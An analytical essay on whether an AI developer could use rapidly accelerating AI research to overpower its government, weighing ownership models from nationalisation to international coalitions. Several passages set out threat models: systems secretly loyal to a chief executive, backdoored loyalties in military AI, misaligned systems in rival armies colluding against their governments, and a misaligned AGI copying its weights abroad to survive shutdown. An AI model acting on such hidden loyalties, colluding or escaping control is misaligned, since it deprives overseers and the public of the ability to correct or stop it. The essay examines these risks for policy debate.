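Cotra points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. She thinks a gap of a few months would matter far more once AI could do AI research as well as people. The leading firm's system would help build a better one, which would do the next round of research even faster. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version an intelligence explosion.

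Suppose a second firm always reaches each level of ability three months after the leader. At any moment, the gap between them is whatever the leader achieved in the last three months. If AI makes research go ten times as fast as usual, the gap is:

3 months × 10 = 30 months of ordinary progress

Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Claude could not look at a photo or search the internet in late 2023. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app.

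The second firm would still reach the leader's present level three months later, so the leader would have a large but brief advantage, unless it used those months to hold its rivals back.

Cotra describes two ways a firm could turn such a lead into power over a state. First, it could sell its system to the government. Police and armed forces need AI to defend against other people's AI, and if one firm's system were far better than the rest, they might have to rely on it completely. If that system were secretly loyal to the firm's chief executive, the government would be like one staffed by foreign double agents. Second, the firm could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American military.

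For a firm to overpower a state in either way, several things would have to be true:

- AI speeds up research by a large factor for months, without running short of chips, data or ideas.
- Rivals don't steal, copy or rediscover the leader's methods.
- Better software quickly produces weapons or makes officials dependent on the firm, although factories and armies take time to build.
- The system obeys the firm or the person who runs it.
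- The government doesn't notice, or doesn't act until it is too late.

### How much AI is speeding up research now

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Allowing for other kinds of uncertainty, it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

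The table shows what different speeds would mean for a three-month lead and for a government that took seven months to act, the time the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude.

| Pace of research | Gap from a three-month lead | Progress while a government takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate) | 5.7 months | 13 months |
| 3 times (top of METR's range) | 9 months | 21 months |
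| 10 times (Cotra's kind of scenario) | 30 months | 70 months |

The gaps in the last two columns are measured in months of ordinary progress. At METR's estimate, a three-month lead equals less than six months of ordinary progress, which is an advantage in business but hardly enough to threaten an army.

Progress at ten times the usual pace would be far faster than anything METR measured. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's overall progress only roughly doubled. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, or the parts of research that AI can't yet speed up may be limiting overall progress. METR also found that AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

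But progress could speed up quickly. METR saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. A naive extrapolation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either fast or slow progress.

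### Whether a government would step in first

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to do so than a government or a group of governments, because the company's home state starts with far more force, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over, or threaten to, once it becomes dangerously powerful.

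If officials took AGI seriously, existing laws on military technology, secrecy and defence production may already give them enough power over its developers, but they might not need to use those laws. A few officials could visit each leading developer and ask for regular updates, and the developer would gain little by refusing and going to court. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours even though the order's legal basis was doubtful, which fits this prediction. However, the order restricted only foreigners' use of the two models, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using them for internal research, which is where an intelligence explosion would start.

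Officials can also act quickly when they are alarmed. The Commerce Department sent its letter a day after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary. Even a developer working at ten times its usual pace would make only about ten days' normal progress in that day. Going through Congress or the courts would take months, though. So a firm could get ahead of the government mainly if officials learned about its system late.

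That could happen, because the clearest evidence of Anthropic's acceleration came from three models that it had not released. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. Anthropic invited METR in but kept the right to remove anything from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast AI is improving, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

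A government has stronger tools than a non-profit. Thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to ask for METR's full report. Congress could do that without a new law, but its members would have to suspect that the report was worth reading. The companies that rent chips to Anthropic or OpenAI might also notice a sudden change in how much computing a developer used for its own research. Google could hide such a change more easily because it owns most of its machines.

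A secret project also needs staff who keep it secret, and AI researchers have not been very discreet. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and kept his job. An attempt to overpower the government would presumably alarm many more employees than ordinary research does. But staff can be very loyal to a leader, as OpenAI's staff were to Altman in 2023, and many own shares that would lose value if the government intervened. A firm would also depend less on its employees as AI took over their work. Claude already wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

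A government has far more force at its disposal than an AI developer. No developer has an army, and police can reach the buildings and electricity supply its machines need. Cotra replies that the police and the army might depend on the developer's system by the time AGI arrived. If one developer were 30 months ahead, the military could still switch to a rival's system, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Claude, but the replacement would be much weaker.

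A firm might also get its way through persuasion instead of force. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei warned that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their huge numbers of users, and said the governance of these companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. Lobbyists in 2026 had limited success when voters were paying attention. An AGI that could tailor an argument to each voter and official might do much better, although nobody has shown that a system can change people's minds on that scale.

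A firm would probably need both a very fast speed-up and a long period of secrecy to overpower its own government. If the speed-up were somewhat slower, the government would most likely take more control. A reader named Linch predicted this in a comment on Cotra's essay, expecting partial or full nationalisation, with the president's officials deciding in detail what values the systems should have. Forethought expects something similar and worries that a government would set up such a project in haste, without involving other countries.

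### Leaving AGI to private firms

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues for private ownership of AI companies. He thinks people find out which ideas work when many firms try them in a market. He says a government with a stake in AI companies would have to decide which firms, technical approaches and uses deserve support, and that this would slow innovation and threaten free speech. He opposes outright government ownership, small government shareholdings and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies. He argues that governments can deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

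This is a good argument as long as firms compete. A customer who distrusts one developer can go to another, and officials can compare what several developers tell them. If one firm pulled far ahead, customers and officials would lose those checks, and general laws would work only if the government could still enforce them against that firm.

Cotra suggests two rules that might keep private ownership safe. Developers would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally, so that no firm could keep a much better system for itself. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and have internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing this. An independent body would check that firms followed both rules.

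A duty to sell every internal model could conflict with other safety measures. If Anthropic had been obliged to sell Mythos 5 to anyone, many more people could have misused its hacking abilities. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes this conflict as the main disagreement between developers that summer, when they sent Washington competing plans for superintelligence. Some wanted to make AI safe by spreading it widely, and others by containing it. A compromise would be to give several independent bodies access to internal models without selling them to the public.

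Governments could also try to keep several firms at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a closer race would leave each firm less time to make its systems safe.

### Public ownership

The journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says it can't be left in the hands of oligarchs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for one emergency power doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he is right that the public has to take the developers' word for a great deal, and that they have a financial interest in how powerful their products seem.

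Taimur Baig, the chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, made a more detailed case in May 2026. According to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, they argue that advanced AI could disrupt power grids or help someone design a pathogen, and that states already control nuclear technology for similar reasons. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. Finally, they think the public deserves a share of the profits because it paid for much of the early research and produced the training data. In a later podcast, DBS's *Kopi Time E178*, they answered critics who said nationalisation was too late, not feasible or bad for innovation.

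The argument about profits doesn't require state control, because a government can tax AI companies or hold non-voting shares in them and give the money to its citizens. The arguments about safety and political power concern control, so they matter more here.

The Business Times article replies that nobody can restrict access to code already on millions of laptops the way inspectors can restrict access to uranium. It also predicts that a government would build AI more slowly and less well than private firms do. The first point applies to open-weight models, but much less to the most capable systems, whose owners keep the weights private. The article accepts that the nuclear comparison works best for those systems. It recommends that states "hold the keys" to the few that could cause a catastrophe and regulate everything else.

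Some supporters of nationalisation would gladly accept slower development. The more serious risk is that another country's firms or government would reach AGI first. A state that nationalised its own developers would have to persuade rivals to slow down too, or take that risk.

Nationalisation would also concentrate power. In June 2026 the US government could stop Anthropic from offering a model, but Anthropic still decided how to train it and what it would refuse to do, so each limited the other. If the government owned the developer, the same officials would control the army and could stop a system, choose who ran it and decide what it was for.

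### One company with shareholders around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different arrangement in 2025, in which one or more companies would develop AGI and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Rival powers such as China could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would still regulate the companies' products, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks this is easier to achieve than a new international organisation because it relies on property law, which already works fairly well, and because rich and powerful investors would have a personal reason to defend it.

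He also suggests spreading the company's data centres over several countries so that no single government could easily take everything. Location could then help restrain the United States, because if it broke its promise, other host states could seize the machines on their own soil. Those states might get only the chips, without a usable model, but the threat might still make Washington hesitate.

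Bostrom argues that his plan would be fairer to the rest of the world than a nationalised American project. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared control of AGI equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be:

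1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is slightly less unequal, at about 0.90 to 0.92, but the calculation treats owning shares as having influence. Anthropic's stock market listing largely separated the two. Anyone who could buy American shares could buy Anthropic's in November 2026, but its founders and its trust kept control. Foreign investors got a share of the profits and almost no say in how the company uses its models. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, so a company following his proposal would have to give up the kind of arrangement that most leading developers have chosen.

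The plan also depends on a promise that an American president may not want to make or keep. In 2025 the Trump administration used pressure to obtain part of Intel, and in 2026 the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore its controls on Anthropic. A treaty or a law would be harder to break than an informal assurance, but the more powerful AGI looked, the more a government would gain by breaking any of them.

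### A project run by several states

If the first AGI project could become a world government, Forethought leans towards having a coalition of democratic countries run it. Companies don't have institutions for governing people, and an AGI built by one would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. A single government could turn authoritarian. If a member of a coalition did so, the others could object and would have some power to resist.

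It proposes a temporary first arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first worldwide satellite network, worked this way, with interim rules from 1964 and permanent ones from 1973. Large countries would have more votes, but each member's number would be fixed so that it could not increase its share by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits from AGI and credible assurances that AGI would not be used to violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the model's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres.

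Forethought defends leaving out non-democracies partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a worldwide body. It also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

A third reason is less convincing. Forethought points out that going from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. But the second step would also bring in more than 7 billion people, and somebody in Nigeria or Indonesia has little reason to judge the plan by ratios.

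The coalition would be hard to form in time, because governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty of this importance and no international organisation runs a frontier AI system today. If research were going at ten times the usual pace, the leading firm would make 20 years of ordinary progress during two years of talks. The coalition would therefore have to exist before the speed-up began, when governments would have less reason to believe they needed it. A project with staff from many countries would also have more trouble protecting the weights from spies. Forethought says that it holds its recommendations weakly and has not weighed every other consideration.

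### How state control could pass to one leader

In a 2025 Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a danger that affects all of these plans, especially state ownership. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, civil servants can resign, and engineers can tell the press. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader could seize power with far fewer willing people.

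The paper discusses three ways this could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that follow only that person's orders. Someone who helped train a system could give it a secret loyalty, which might go undetected even after the army or the civil service had adopted the system. Or a small group with sole access to a system much better than anyone else's could use it to gain power through planning, persuasion or hacking.

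Elected governments have kept powerful projects secret from their own legislatures. Only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president. A nationalised AGI project would probably be similarly secret, at least at first, to keep foreign spies from stealing the model's weights.

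The three researchers recommend that developers train systems to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable models. In the United States, for example, Congress and the courts could use the same systems as the president. Cotra's proposal that models obey the law instead of the company would serve much the same purpose.

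The D.C. Circuit's ruling that trained refusals can count as manipulation may make that harder in the American military. A defence secretary might use the same reasoning to exclude a model that refused orders it considered illegal. A court could treat clearly illegal orders differently, since the case was about uses the Pentagon considered lawful. But during a crisis, somebody would still have to decide which orders were illegal, possibly within minutes.

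### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All of these plans assume that people will keep making the important decisions. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that executives at other companies increasingly opposed this view. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement that NDTV Profit published in full (*Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*), he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that people have claimed for thousands of years that autocrats decide faster and better, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-determination.

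Some of his earlier remarks sounded different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him telling The New York Times in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits a distinction he drew in November between governing society, which he wants people to keep doing, and specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he is often happy to leave to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and order people around, but this was a forecast and doesn't show that he wanted it to happen.

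His competitors responded by presenting themselves as defenders of human control. Altman called it a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer if they must "lose all agency and control and voice in the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. But Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting an eventual handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expects it thinks it would be good.

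Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He has a point, since all the companies are making models that do longer tasks with less supervision. But his distinction leaves a problem open for all of them, because choosing a target or approving a loan can be a specific task, and a government consists largely of such tasks. An army that has to respond to an attack in seconds may let AI decide because a person would be too slow. People could lose most of their control this way without anyone proposing a handover.

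### A system that nobody controls

A firm or government that owns an AGI might still be unable to control it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to find one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimates the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. These are personal judgements, and nobody can reliably calculate such a number. They still matter because some of the people making them are responsible for keeping the systems under control.

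The owner of a badly misaligned AI system can't direct it, although the system may appear obedient for a long time. Cotra considers a future in which AI runs both the American and the Chinese armed forces. Developers in both countries are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so both systems could be misaligned. Even if the systems had different goals, they might gain more by cooperating against the two governments than by fighting each other. In that case, it would make little difference whether a firm, a president or a coalition of states had built them first.

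Amodei says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision. A government could require that supervision, but rules about who owns a developer don't provide it. A government project racing China could be as careless as a private firm racing its competitors.

If an AGI were misaligned, the location of the machines might matter more than in any dispute between a firm and a state. The system would still need chips and electricity, and data centre staff could cut the power without the developer's help. But they would have to notice the problem in time, and be able to shut the system down without also shutting off hospitals, banks and air defences that had come to depend on it. If the system had already copied its weights to other countries, it could keep running there on a smaller scale until somebody found those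 machines too.
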